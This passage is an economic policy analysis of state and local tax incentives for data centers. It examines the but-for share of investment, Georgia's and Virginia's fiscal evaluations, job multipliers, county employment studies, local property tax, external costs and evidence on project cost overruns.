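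But even a data center that could be built almost anywhere needs a great deal of power. According to a University of Georgia evaluation of the state's exemption, the cost and availability of electricity are by far the most important consideration in choosing a site, and companies usually look at tax incentives last, after natural hazards, existing infrastructure and electricity costs have narrowed the candidates to a short list. A state with spare power and suitable land might win many of these projects without an exemption. Cloud and colocation sites often need to be close to customers, which ties them to particular regions.

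Bahar and Wright (2026), in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a Brookings Institution study, compared incentives with construction investment in counties that have data centers. Incentives came to about 2 percent of the investment in counties with hyperscale sites and 62 percent in counties with colocation sites. They conclude that power, land and fiber decide where hyperscale sites go, and that subsidies may matter more for colocation. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors to Brookings, but this finding does not help them defend their tax breaks.)

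Neither percentage measures the share of investment that the subsidy caused. A saving of 2 percent on a $5 billion campus is $100 million, which could still affect a company's choice between two otherwise equal sites. The 62 percent is too high to be sales tax on the construction itself. It may include tax waived on tenants' servers, whose cost would not be in a construction total. If so, the subsidy would be a much smaller share of combined spending by landlords and tenants, and the difference from hyperscale sites would be smaller.

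So it seems reasonable to start with an estimate somewhat above Bartik's range for a project with several workable sites, and within that range for one that depends on a particular power supply or customer base. This evidence doesn't support 90 percent as a general assumption.

An incentive can be worth its cost even when the share is low. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives* (Bartik 2026), funded partly by the clean energy group RMI, covers 50 of the largest clean energy projects in the United States. It reports that more than two-thirds bring state residents benefits that exceed the cost of the incentives. This test is broader than the formula above, which counts only tax. Data centers have few permanent jobs, so residents' wages are less likely to make up for a fiscal loss.

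### Georgia's estimate fell from 90 percent to 30 percent

Georgia's state auditor has twice commissioned an evaluation of the exemption from the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government. In 2022, so few companies had used the exemption that the state could not release their tax data. According to a summary by the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, the institute instead evaluated a hypothetical $800 million data center and assumed a but-for share of 90 percent.

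By 2025, the institute had state records on 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states. The researchers used these to estimate that the exemption accounted for 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia and that the other 70 percent would probably have occurred without it.

The researchers used a fixed-effects regression, which in effect compares each state with itself over time. This controls for lasting differences between states, such as climate. They also adjusted for electricity rates, labor supply and wages in the data processing industry. In principle, the regression then isolates the change in data center activity associated with having an exemption.

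This is a better basis than a figure borrowed from another state, but the estimate is still fragile. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts published the full evaluation without the model's coefficients, margin of error or sample period, so readers can't tell whether the data could distinguish 30 percent from 10 or 50. The model also uses data center employment instead of investment. The researchers estimated that employment by multiplying floor area by a staffing ratio from Georgia's exemption applications, so a building full of AI processors counts the same as one of equal size with far cheaper machines.

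Two further problems come with the method:

- Legislatures do not adopt exemptions at random. If a state passes one just as its market takes off, the model may credit the exemption with growth that was already coming.
- An exemption may take a project from a state in the comparison group. One state then gains a project and the other loses it, so the gap between them exaggerates the effect.

The researchers also describe the 30 percent as an estimate for the period since 2022, yet they apply it to every year from 2018 to 2030. Their Minnesota study, *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025), used the same kind of model but lowered the share from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024, as other states added exemptions or made them easier to get. Justice and Shepherd also considered a synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted blend of other states that resembled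 it before the policy began. They rejected it because of concerns about its validity and a lack of data.

JLARC drew the opposite conclusion about competition, arguing in 2019 that Virginia's exemption had a sizable influence because more states were competing for data centers. The disagreement is partly about what the exemption is compared with. When every neighboring state has an exemption, adopting one no longer gives a state an advantage, but being the only state to repeal one could put it at a disadvantage. A model of what happened when states adopted exemptions may understate the effect of repeal, which is what a legislator considering repeal needs to know.

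On December 24, 2025, the Georgia auditor released a summary that credited data centers with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs. GPB (2026), Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that in January the auditor cut these figures to 8,505 and 1,641 without explaining the error. The new figures are 30 percent of the old ones, so the first summary had counted every job connected with the data centers, including the 70 percent that would have existed without the exemption. The correction lowered the number of jobs attributed to the exemption and left the estimate of total data center jobs unchanged.

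The revised summary from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts still gives the fiscal return as 4 percent, but its figures of $41.5 million in new state tax and $474.2 million in waived tax imply a return of about 9 percent. The full evaluation does not report a fiscal return of 4 percent. The closest match is a "4%" in the title of a table about forgone revenue, where it appears to be the state's sales tax rate.

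Even the 9 percent figure does not measure the state's gain or loss, because the evaluation treats all $474.2 million as lost. If the exemption caused 30 percent of the activity, the state would have collected no sales tax on that part without it. The state therefore lost only the tax on the other 70 percent, or about $332 million. Subtracting the $41.5 million in new revenue leaves a net loss of about $290 million for 2025, compared with $433 million in the evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that the forgone revenue depends on the but-for share.

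If the subsidy caused 90 percent of the investment, as assumed in 2022, the same data would show a gain of about $77 million. The state budget breaks even only at a share of about 77 percent. That threshold is high partly because the calculation leaves out local property tax.

The evaluation also estimates that each dollar of net revenue given up from 2018 to 2030 produces $2.86 of value added in Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. But most of that value added is private income, which the state cannot spend. The researchers also attribute the high return to the construction of new data centers, so it would fall if building slowed. In Minnesota, where construction had dwindled, they found $0.98 of value added per dollar, less than the $1.19 from ordinary public spending.

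### Virginia's break-even is about 38 percent

Virginia's data allow a fuller calculation because they include local revenue. For investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025, the Virginia Department of Taxation puts R at $5.35 billion over five years and C at $3.23 billion. The break-even share, C/(R + C), is about 38 percent.

The next table shows the gain or loss, in billions of dollars, at different but-for shares. It assumes that the state bore 74 percent of the waived tax, the proportion JLARC found for fiscal 2023. Totals may not add up because of rounding.

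| But-for share | State | Local governments | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 percent (near Bartik's median) | −1.9 | −0.3 | −2.2 |
| 30 percent (Georgia's estimate) | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| 38 percent (combined break-even) | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 50 percent | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| 90 percent (Virginia's assumption) | +1.3 | +3.2 | +4.5 |

Local governments break even if the exemption causes about 19 percent of the investment, whereas the state needs about 58 percent. The local threshold is lower because localities collect the property tax on buildings and equipment but give up only about a quarter of the waived sales tax. Across the wide range of plausible shares between those figures, the exemption makes money for local governments and loses money for the state.

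At 90 percent, the gain in the table is far above the department's estimate of $1.25 billion because the department subtracts the waived tax from the revenue that governments actually collected. If a data center pays $5 in tax and is excused from $3, the treasury has received $5, and there is no reason to subtract the $3 because it never collected it. The comparison should count waived tax only for projects that would have come without the subsidy, since they would have paid it, and the department already includes that amount.

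Because of this double counting, the department calculates a break-even of 75 percent, about twice the correct figure, and a loss at 50 percent, where governments would actually gain. The department partly acknowledges the problem in its list of limitations, where it notes that the program's effective cost would exclude tax on data centers that would not otherwise have come. The error makes the exemption look worse, so it can hardly be an attempt to favor the program.

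Some weaknesses in the data work in the exemption's favor:

- The department counts revenue but not the cost of public services. Local officials told JLARC that data centers themselves need few services, but the revenue also includes taxes from some 22,000 additional jobs, and those workers use schools and roads. If services absorbed 20 percent of R, the break-even would rise to 43 percent.
- The department adds two overlapping five-year periods. Workers already employed in 2024 appear in both, so it seems to count some of their taxes twice.
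- Local abatements and other local incentives are missing, which makes the local gain look larger.

The five-year limit could bias the result in either direction, because the owner will keep paying property tax on the buildings after the fifth year but will by then be buying new servers tax-free. The result also depends heavily on the county's tax rate and depreciation schedule. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring in anywhere from $0.4 million to $10.8 million in local property tax over five years, depending on the county.

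JLARC's own results for the state budget need similar care. In 2019, it found that the state recovered 72 cents in revenue for each dollar it waived between fiscal 2010 and 2017. Its later figure is 48 cents, compared with 17 cents for Virginia's other tax exemptions, as Yancey reported in Cardinal News. Reading the later figure as a loss of 52 cents on the dollar again assumes that the state could have collected every dollar it waived.

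The 2019 figure is based on a but-for share of 90 percent. If the 48 cents is too, the state lost only 10 cents of each waived dollar and came out 38 cents ahead. At Georgia's 30 percent, it would gain 16 cents in new revenue and lose 70, leaving it 54 cents behind. The state would break even at a share of about 65 percent, not far from the 58 percent that the department's data imply. Since most of the evidence suggests a share well below the break-even level, Virginia's state budget probably loses money on the exemption. The state and its localities together come closer to breaking even.

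### Applying the break-even to a single deal

The formula needs one change when the government also spends money. If a project doesn't come, the government keeps the cost of a new road, whereas it could never have collected the waived tax. Let K be spending on public works plus any discount on land. Then:

Gain = bR − (1 − b)C − K

b at break-even = (C + K)/(R + C)

In the hypothetical $2 billion data center priced earlier, the waived taxes are worth $307 million in present value, and the road, water main and land discount are worth another $20 million. If the project would pay $300 million in other taxes over the same 20 years, also in present value, the break-even share is 327/607, or about 54 percent. At a share of 30 percent, the governments lose about $145 million, and at 90 percent they gain about $219 million.

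For one project, the share is best understood as the probability that the company would go elsewhere without the subsidy. If the company might build a smaller version instead, as Google did, the evaluator should count only the part that would be lost. An evaluator can then ask whether 54 percent is believable. The company should be able to name the competing sites, show that each could supply enough power by the date it needs, and compare the full costs, including any subsidy offered there. If the rival site would get power two years later, the tax break is unlikely to decide where the company builds.

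The share of investment that a subsidy causes also depends on when the government offers it. The promise of tax-free replacement servers can influence where a company builds, because companies typically weigh costs over 15 to 20 years when choosing a site. Once a company has paid for the building and power connection, it is less likely to leave over the tax on its next set of servers. A government deciding whether to extend an exemption for existing sites should therefore assume a lower share than it would for new ones.

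## Measuring local jobs, income and other gains

Supporters of data centers usually cite jobs first, and their totals are large. NVTC's *Virginia data centers drive $40 billion in statewide economic impact* (2026), from a technology trade group, attributes more than 112,000 jobs in 2025 to the industry. Operators claiming Virginia's tax exemption reported employing 9,395 people in fiscal 2025, about one-twelfth as many. Most of the difference comes from construction work and a multiplier, an estimate of how many other jobs each data center job supports.

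### How multipliers produce large totals

A consultant starts with a project's planned spending and splits it by type, such as electrical work, servers and wages. For each type, the consultant estimates how much goes to local businesses and how many jobs each dollar supports. An input-output model, built on a table of what each industry buys from the others, then follows the money through later rounds of spending. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, the job total has three parts: direct jobs in building and running the site, indirect jobs at suppliers, and induced jobs at businesses where both groups of workers spend their pay.

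JLARC commissioned such an analysis for its 2024 report. The consultants used a commercial model called IMPLAN and the industry's average yearly spending from fiscal 2021 to 2023.

| Phase | Direct jobs | Indirect and induced jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 35,000 | 24,000 | 59,000 |
| Operations | 4,400 | 10,600 | 15,000 |
| Total | 39,400 | 34,600 | 74,000 |

A jobs multiplier means little unless the consultant states which workers count as direct. The operations row implies that each data center job supports another 2.4, but its direct jobs exclude contractors who work full time at data centers, such as electricians and guards. JLARC put the on-site workforce, including contractors, at more than 8,000. If the model counts those contractors as indirect jobs, as seems likely, moving them to the direct column would cut the multiplier from 2.4 to less than one without changing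 the total number of jobs.

The share of spending that stays local matters just as much. Construction makes up only about 20 percent of data center investment in Virginia, and most of the money for equipment goes to companies in other states or countries. A model that counted all of a $2 billion project as local spending would exaggerate the project's effect several times over.

Even a careful model gives a gross figure, because it normally assumes that workers are available and that hiring them doesn't take them from other work. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to wire a data center, the model counts the new job but doesn't subtract the hospital project's loss. It also leaves out whatever the government would have done with the waived tax.

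A rough comparison with existing sites can help identify an extreme forecast. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper on Brazil, cites an input-output study that FGV Projetos, a consulting firm, conducted for two companies, including the operator Scala Data Centers. The study estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would support about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. Virginia's data centers use about 5,050 megawatts, so JLARC's 15,000 operations jobs come to roughly 300 per 100 megawatts, even including indirect and induced jobs. Lower Brazilian wages could explain part of the gap, since the same spending pays more people, but they don't adequately explain a sixfold difference.

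### Counting construction, permanent and distant jobs

Construction jobs are temporary, so an evaluator should count them in job-years (one person working for one year). Data center companies told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak, and employs about 50 people once it opens. If the site averages 750 workers over 18 months, construction provides 1,125 job-years, similar to the 1,000 that the permanent staff provide over 20 years. Adding the peak construction workforce to the permanent staff to get "1,550 jobs," as a press release might, leaves out how long the jobs last.

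Construction can be steady work in a large market. A Northern Virginia electrical union told JLARC that its apprentice classes had grown from 300 to 500 in several years, and many workers there go straight from one data center to the next. But the 59,000 construction-phase jobs last only as long as companies keep building at the same pace. In a rural county with one project, the crew may come from elsewhere and leave when the building opens.

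An assessment should count jobs outside the area separately. A server factory in another state gains from the project, and businesses that use the data center's computing may gain too. *Data Centers* argues for including the jobs that computing makes possible elsewhere. That is reasonable in a national assessment, but a county can't count those jobs as a return on its own tax break.

### What happened in counties that got data centers

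Three studies from 2026 use past data center openings to estimate the net effect, and all three have to account for companies choosing places that were already doing well. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, found that private employment grew 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007 in counties that later got a large data center, and 7.8 percent in others. Using a standard regression, they estimated that data centers raised employment by 15 percent. The estimate fell to about 4 percent when they compared each data center county with a blend of others that had followed the same path beforehand.

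Since May, Bahar and Wright have enlarged their sample from about 770 facilities to about 1,500. They now compare places where companies built data centers with the sites of 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. The canceled sites had presumably passed many of the same tests for power, land and fiber. Over the decade after a first large data center, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. These industries start small, so the gain in a typical county is only 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

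The May version had implied about 4,400 more jobs in the median county and wages about 3 percent higher. The drop from 4,400 to 100–200 overstates the revision, because the first figure covers all private employment and the second seems to cover only the two industries. The closest comparable figure in the May version is a gain of 500 jobs in the information sector. But the May results already gave a reason to doubt that data centers caused the growth, since total employment rose by 5.8 percent in counties with one large data center and by only 2.5 percent in counties with several.

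The new comparison also has weaknesses. If companies canceled some projects because the local economy was weakening, the comparison would overstate the benefits of data centers. The sample of 52 projects is also small.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, followed American counties from 1995 to 2020. They used instrumental variables, a method that uses only the part of data center growth that outside factors predict. One instrument combined a county's distance from long-haul fiber with data center growth in China. The other combined the county's share of the country's urban college population in 1980 with growth in the rest of the world. They assumed that data center growth in China is unrelated to the fortunes of any particular American county, while old fiber routes affect which counties benefit when the industry expands.

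Each 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue was associated with about 3.9 percent more employment by 2020. Comparing counties only within the same state reduced the employment estimate to 2.6 percent, which was no longer statistically significant, and almost eliminated the construction effect. The gains in data processing jobs, household income and home prices remained.

The college instrument is harder to accept because counties with many graduates in 1980 prospered afterward for many reasons besides data centers, yet it provides most of the predictive power. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both instruments with new ones based on the points where a data center can connect to the network and on terrain that made fiber routes cheap to build. The new instruments do not systematically predict county outcomes from before the industry's expansion. The revised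 estimates still show gains in employment and now also show gains in payroll.

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and about 3.5 percent in the longer term. Nearly all the gain was in metropolitan counties. In less populous counties, the effects on jobs and wages were negligible, though Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* notes a small fall in unemployment. Yue and Zeng attribute the difference to cities already having the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data center needs, which a rural county has to bring in.

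| Study | Comparison | Effect on jobs | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with canceled projects | 100 to 200 in a typical county | None |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with less growth predicted by the instruments | 3.9 percent per 2.7-fold rise in data center revenue | Total wages up 5.9 percent |
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties, negligible elsewhere | Up 5.5 percent in metropolitan counties |

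### Why the results differ and what they imply for gigawatt sites

The studies partly measure different things. Yue and Zeng's long-term effect includes any data centers that followed the first one. Alvarez and colleagues measure the growth of a county's whole industry over up to 25 years, and most of that growth was in big cities. An employment gain of 3.5 percent in a county with 100,000 jobs would be 3,500 jobs, or 70 for every worker at a site that employs 50. A single data center is unlikely to have produced that gain, so either it was the first of a cluster or the estimate still includes growth that would have happened anyway.

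For a single proposed site, the canceled-project comparison is the safest starting point. A forecast of thousands of lasting local jobs needs specific evidence, such as signed supplier contracts. Another reason for caution is that Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, found no measurable effect of data centers on total employment in Texas counties, according to Bahar and Wright's summary.

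This evidence mostly predates the AI boom. Alvarez and colleagues' main results stop in 2020, and Bahar and Wright's data stop in 2024. The May paper described a typical hyperscale campus as drawing 100 to 500 megawatts, so a gigawatt site draws at least twice as much.

Job estimates scaled up from older data centers depend on the unit used. Virginia's data centers employ about 1.6 on-site workers per megawatt, which would mean 1,600 at a one-gigawatt site. They also employ about one per 5,000 square feet, which would mean 800 if the site covered 4 million square feet. AI equipment uses far more power in the same space, so the two ratios can give different results. Staff mostly look after buildings and machines, so floor area and the number of machines are probably better guides than power or cost.

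The construction effect could be larger than any in the data, because a gigawatt site needs a bigger crew for longer. But AI training sites can be built in remote places with spare power, and Yue and Zeng found the least benefit in rural counties.

### Local property tax is the best fiscal argument for hosting

Data centers can bring a county a lot of tax revenue even if they create few jobs. Loudoun County, outside Washington, has about half of Virginia's data center industry. Its economic development director, Buddy Rizer, expected $1.2 billion in data center tax revenue this year, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The county has used the money to build 32 schools and cut its real estate tax rate by 48 cents per $100 of value over 13 years. Neighboring Prince William County expects $549.7 million in fiscal 2027, up from about $52 million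 in fiscal 2020, Potomac Local (2026) reported.

In return, the data centers need few public services, whereas an office park that paid as much tax would bring thousands of commuters.

Much of the revenue depends on equipment that loses value quickly. Loudoun taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and a server's taxable value falls by half after one year, according to Bisnow, a real estate news site. Suppose a county uses the same rate and assesses $1 billion of servers at 50 percent of their cost in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. It would collect about $21 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. If the owner then bought new servers at the same cost, the county would collect about $21 million in the sixth year. If the owner kept the old ones and their assessment stayed at 10 percent, it would collect about $4 million.

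The total is therefore hard to forecast. During the pandemic, Loudoun's equipment was worth $10.1 billion instead of the expected $11.2 billion, which left the county's budget $60 million short, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Loudoun County budget hit by data center $60m tax revenue shortfall*. County staff suspected that chip shortages had delayed installations.

A longer-range forecast missed by more. Loudoun County staff once projected that the equipment tax alone would raise $1.37 billion in fiscal 2026, or $1.06 billion in the downside case, according to the trade association NetChoice. Rizer's $1.2 billion covers all data center taxes, including those on buildings. Prince William County, a smaller market, collected $144.2 million from data center buildings and land in 2024, according to its *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Loudoun presumably collects more than that on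 buildings and land, which would leave less than $1.06 billion from equipment. Its equipment tax has therefore probably fallen short of even the downside case, though it still raises far more than the $330 million collected in fiscal 2020.

Loudoun also depends increasingly on one industry. Data centers provided 31 percent of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023. They generated 38 percent of general fund revenue when the county administrator proposed the fiscal 2026 budget, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. They make up 71 percent of the business property in the county's tax base, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). A county in this position can spend the money on buildings and reserves, which it can stop adding to in a bad year. Hiring permanent staff or cutting other tax rates is riskier, because both are painful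 to reverse. Loudoun and Prince William have both set up reserve or stabilization funds, but they have also lowered their real estate tax rates.

A growing tax base can also reduce state school aid. Virginia uses a formula called the Local Composite Index to estimate how much of its school costs each locality can pay. When Franklin County's index rose, the county lost about $3.7 million in state funding, according to Cardinal News. So far, data center counties have fared well under the formula. The Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *HB 1600, Conference Report* lists an index of 0.55 for Loudoun, which means the county is expected to cover about 55 percent of standard costs, and 0.80 for Lancaster County, which has fewer than 1,000 students. A 2026 bill to add data center revenue to the formula failed, according to LegiList's *Local composite index school funding formula; data center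 revenue* (2026).

Other states use other formulas, and legislators can change them, so a county should ask its state's education department to recalculate local school aid with the project included. A school district fares worst when the formula counts the property at full value while an abatement waives the tax on it, because the district loses aid and collects no tax from the property to replace it.

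### Separating the data center's value from the subsidy's

Loudoun's revenue is evidence that hosting data centers can pay, but much weaker evidence that subsidizing them does. The county had fiber, land and cheap power, and its region had an internet exchange point by the 1990s, so some of its data centers would have come without a state exemption. An evaluator should first estimate the project's total net benefit, then credit the subsidy only with the share that would not have occurred without it.

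The same applies to jobs, and a job is worth less to the community than its full salary. If a worker earns $100,000 at the data center and would have earned $80,000 elsewhere, the gain is $20,000. In the hypothetical $2 billion project from the earlier sections, governments lost about $145 million at a but-for share of 30 percent. Suppose that project creates 150 long-term jobs that last 20 years and 2,000 job-years of construction work, each with a gain of $20,000 a year. At a 4 percent discount rate, the long-term jobs are worth about $41 million and the construction work about $40 million. Only 30 percent of that total, or about $24 million, is attributable to the subsidy.

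If every one of these workers would otherwise have earned nothing, the subsidy's share would rise to about $121 million, which still does not cover the lost tax revenue. Job gains might justify a subsidy that comes close to breaking even fiscally, especially in a place with high unemployment.

Governments may be able to bargain for more local benefits. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, argue that the usual quick and secretive deal leaves little lasting local benefit, but that competition for large sites and grid access has given regions new bargaining power. Training programs or shared investments could raise the value of hosting a data center, but they count as gains from the subsidy only if the company would not have provided them without it.

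### Costs to enter beside the gains

Some costs fall on people who get none of the tax revenue or wages:

- **Housing.** A 2 to 5 percent rise in home prices benefits owners and hurts renters and first-time buyers, so it is mostly a transfer, not a net gain. A large temporary workforce also adds to demand for housing and transport, as the consultancy Chmura points out.
- **Public services.** Any new residents who come for the work use schools and roads.
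- **Noise and land.** About a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, and JLARC found that constant low-frequency noise bothers some neighbors even when it is within legal limits. The land might also have held housing or a business with more workers.
- **Pollution.** Backup diesel generators account for less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions. The power plants that supply data centers may do more harm, and JLARC's economic model left those costs out.
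- **Electricity.** Higher bills for other customers can outweigh local gains, and the power contract determines much of that risk.

Both sides of the debate over water use quote accurate figures. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) cites an estimate that American data centers directly consumed 17.4 billion gallons in 2023 and another 211 billion through power generation, together less than 1 percent of national consumption. JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia use no more water than a large office building. But water utilities have to build for peak rather than average demand, and Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that many communities lack the spare capacity to meet data centers' peak demand, especially on the hottest days. The water cost to enter in an evaluation is therefore the cost of the extra treatment plants and pipes needed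 to meet that peak, minus what the company pays toward them.

Finally, an evaluator should compare the subsidy with the best realistic alternative use of the money, such as school spending or a lower tax rate for everyone, not with leaving it idle.

### Who should pay for national benefits

Some supporters argue that data centers shouldn't be judged only by their local effects, because the United States needs computing capacity to stay ahead of rival countries in AI. They say that blocking data centers means giving up that lead. This argument deserves serious consideration, since military and intelligence agencies use AI, and a country that relied on foreign data centers could lose access in a crisis. Cheaper computing may also make businesses everywhere more productive. Since most of these benefits go to people outside the host county, a county that considered only its own interests might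 turn down a project that the country needs.

The national government has a reason to subsidize AI data centers, since a county can't collect most of the benefit or judge how much capacity the country needs. Federal taxpayers share the gain, and a federal agency could ask for stronger security or reserved computing time, for example, in return.

Expanding national computing capacity is a much weaker reason for a state tax break. If Virginia wins a data center that Georgia would otherwise have had, national capacity does not change, and American taxpayers have paid to move the project. State exemptions could still increase the total by making computing cheaper across the country. But a national assessment would have to include the revenue that every state gives up and an estimate of how much capacity companies would have built without any exemptions. Where a power shortage limits construction,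 another tax break on servers may add very little capacity.

The same mismatch exists within a state. Virginia gives up most of the sales tax, while Loudoun and Prince William collect the property tax. Perez's *Data centers cost VA schools millions* cites a Good Jobs First estimate that the tax breaks cost Virginia's schools more than $250 million in a year, and many of those schools are in counties with no data centers. State Senator Creigh Deeds told SWVA Today that localities that want data centers should provide the incentives themselves. Loudoun could afford to, but a poorer county competing for its first data center might not be able to. The state could then have a good reason to help, provided that it pays for a project the county would otherwise lose.

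## Adjusting promised costs and opening dates using past projects

The calculations so far assume that the company's budget and opening date are accurate. Both are forecasts, and finished projects show how far off such forecasts tend to be.

### The record of finished projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, of the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has spent more than 20 years comparing the costs of large projects with their planners' estimates. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester analyzed 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. They measured inflation-adjusted cost overruns against the estimate at the decision to build. For benefits, they generally compared first-year use, such as passengers or traffic, with the forecast.

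| Project type | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Average benefit shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96 percent | 11 percent |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41 percent | 58 percent |
| Rail | 264 | 40 percent | 34 percent |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36 percent | 19 percent |
| Power plants | 100 | 36 percent | 6 percent |
| Buildings | 24 | 36 percent | 1 percent |
| Bridges | 49 | 32 percent | 4 percent |
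| Roads | 869 | 24 percent | 4 percent |

(The paper's text gives 85 percent for dams.) On average, every type of project cost more than planned, and none was used more than planned. Forecasts did not become more accurate over the 86 years of data. Heavy use sometimes makes up for a cost overrun. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 percent more than estimated, but its benefits were 90 percent higher than forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that this did not happen in 80 percent of projects, though they had both cost and benefit data for only 327.

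Of the project types in this table, buildings and power plants are the most similar to data centers. People used them about as much as planned, so their main problem was cost.

A brochure from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg co-founded, has a wider table that includes the share of projects that overran by at least 50%.

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share at least 50 percent over | Average overrun of those projects |
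|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1 percent | 3 percent | 50 percent |
| Electricity transmission | 8 percent | 4 percent | 166 percent |
| Thermal power | 13 percent | 14 percent | 79 percent |
| Roads | 25 percent | 14 percent | 111 percent |
| Rail | 42 percent | 31 percent | 111 percent |
| Buildings | 51 percent | 25 percent | 158 percent |
| Nuclear power | 117 percent | 53 percent | 205 percent |
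| Olympic Games | 156 percent | 79 percent | 192 percent |

A quarter of building projects ran over by an average of 158 percent, so the other three-quarters must have averaged only about 15 percent. Adding the overall average overrun to every estimate would be too much for most buildings and far too little for some.

Average cost overruns change as the database grows. The average for buildings was 36 percent in the 2021 paper and 51 percent in the brochure. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* gives later averages of 120 percent for nuclear plants, 16 percent for fossil fuel plants and 1 percent for solar power. The ranking of project types changes less. In Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, researchers who studied power plants separately also reported the greatest risk in large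 nuclear and hydroelectric units and much less in wind and solar.

### Why estimates are too low

Planners usually blame overruns on events during the project. The chief executive of a large infrastructure provider told Flyvbjerg and Bester that a high-speed railway had gone over budget because construction took longer than scheduled, tunnelling crews hit unexpected ground conditions and prices rose. They replied that these problems are common on such projects and that the real mistake was to assume they wouldn't happen.

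A low estimate can come from optimism bias, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar ones have, or from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly give a low figure to win approval. An outsider can rarely tell which, but the estimate needs the same correction either way.

A company seeking a tax break for a data center may be tempted to overstate the project's cost, because officials count private investment as a benefit. This is the opposite of a public railway, whose promoter gains from a low estimate because taxpayers provide the money. The evaluator should therefore ask for the budget the company gave its board or lenders and compare it with the figure in the press release. Promising an early opening date helps the company's case whether the stated cost is high or low.

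*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that overruns can appear even when nobody is biased. Suppose a government is considering five roads that would each really cost $100 million. Honest engineers estimate them at $80 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $120 million, which is right on average. If the government builds the road that looks cheapest, it will go 25 percent over budget, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this effect may be present in their data. The winner's curse also applies to a state that picks the data center proposals with the biggest promises and the earliest dates, so those promises need correcting even if every company is honest.

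### What the critics dispute

Researchers disagree about which date's estimate to use when measuring cost overruns. Construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure from the signing of the building contract, which generally makes overruns smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the contract price is the right baseline for judging a builder, but that legislators need to know whether the figure they voted on was accurate.

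The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on the date of the estimate it is measured against. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) examined all 276 national road and rail projects that Sweden finished from 2004 to 2022. They cost an average of 4 percent more than the estimate at the final go-ahead. But in the national plans the paper followed, estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance and that go-ahead. The government seldom dropped a project once it was in the plan, so in practice it chose projects years before it had a good estimate.

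The equivalent date for a data center is when a council or agency promises the subsidy, which may be before the company has a final design or a power contract. The evaluator should use the estimate from that date as the baseline.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that Flyvbjerg's original 258 transport projects did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, but they argue that the true overruns are probably larger, since managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. They point out that 95 percent of the projects in one of Love's own samples ran over budget, compared with 86 percent in theirs. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, answered that the evidence for Flyvbjerg's explanation depends on flaws in the method. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because much of the data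 comes from sources that insist on confidentiality.

The Swedish result gives some reason to doubt that true overruns are larger everywhere. Part of the difference comes from the price index Eliasson used, which rose faster than inflation and so makes Swedish overruns look smaller. But he also cites one study in which overruns averaged 8 percent on Norwegian roads and another in which they averaged 135 percent on roads funded by American development aid. Costs usually exceed early estimates, but the size of the overrun depends on the country, the agency and the date of the estimate. Local records of similar projects are therefore better than a worldwide average, if an evaluator can get enough of them.

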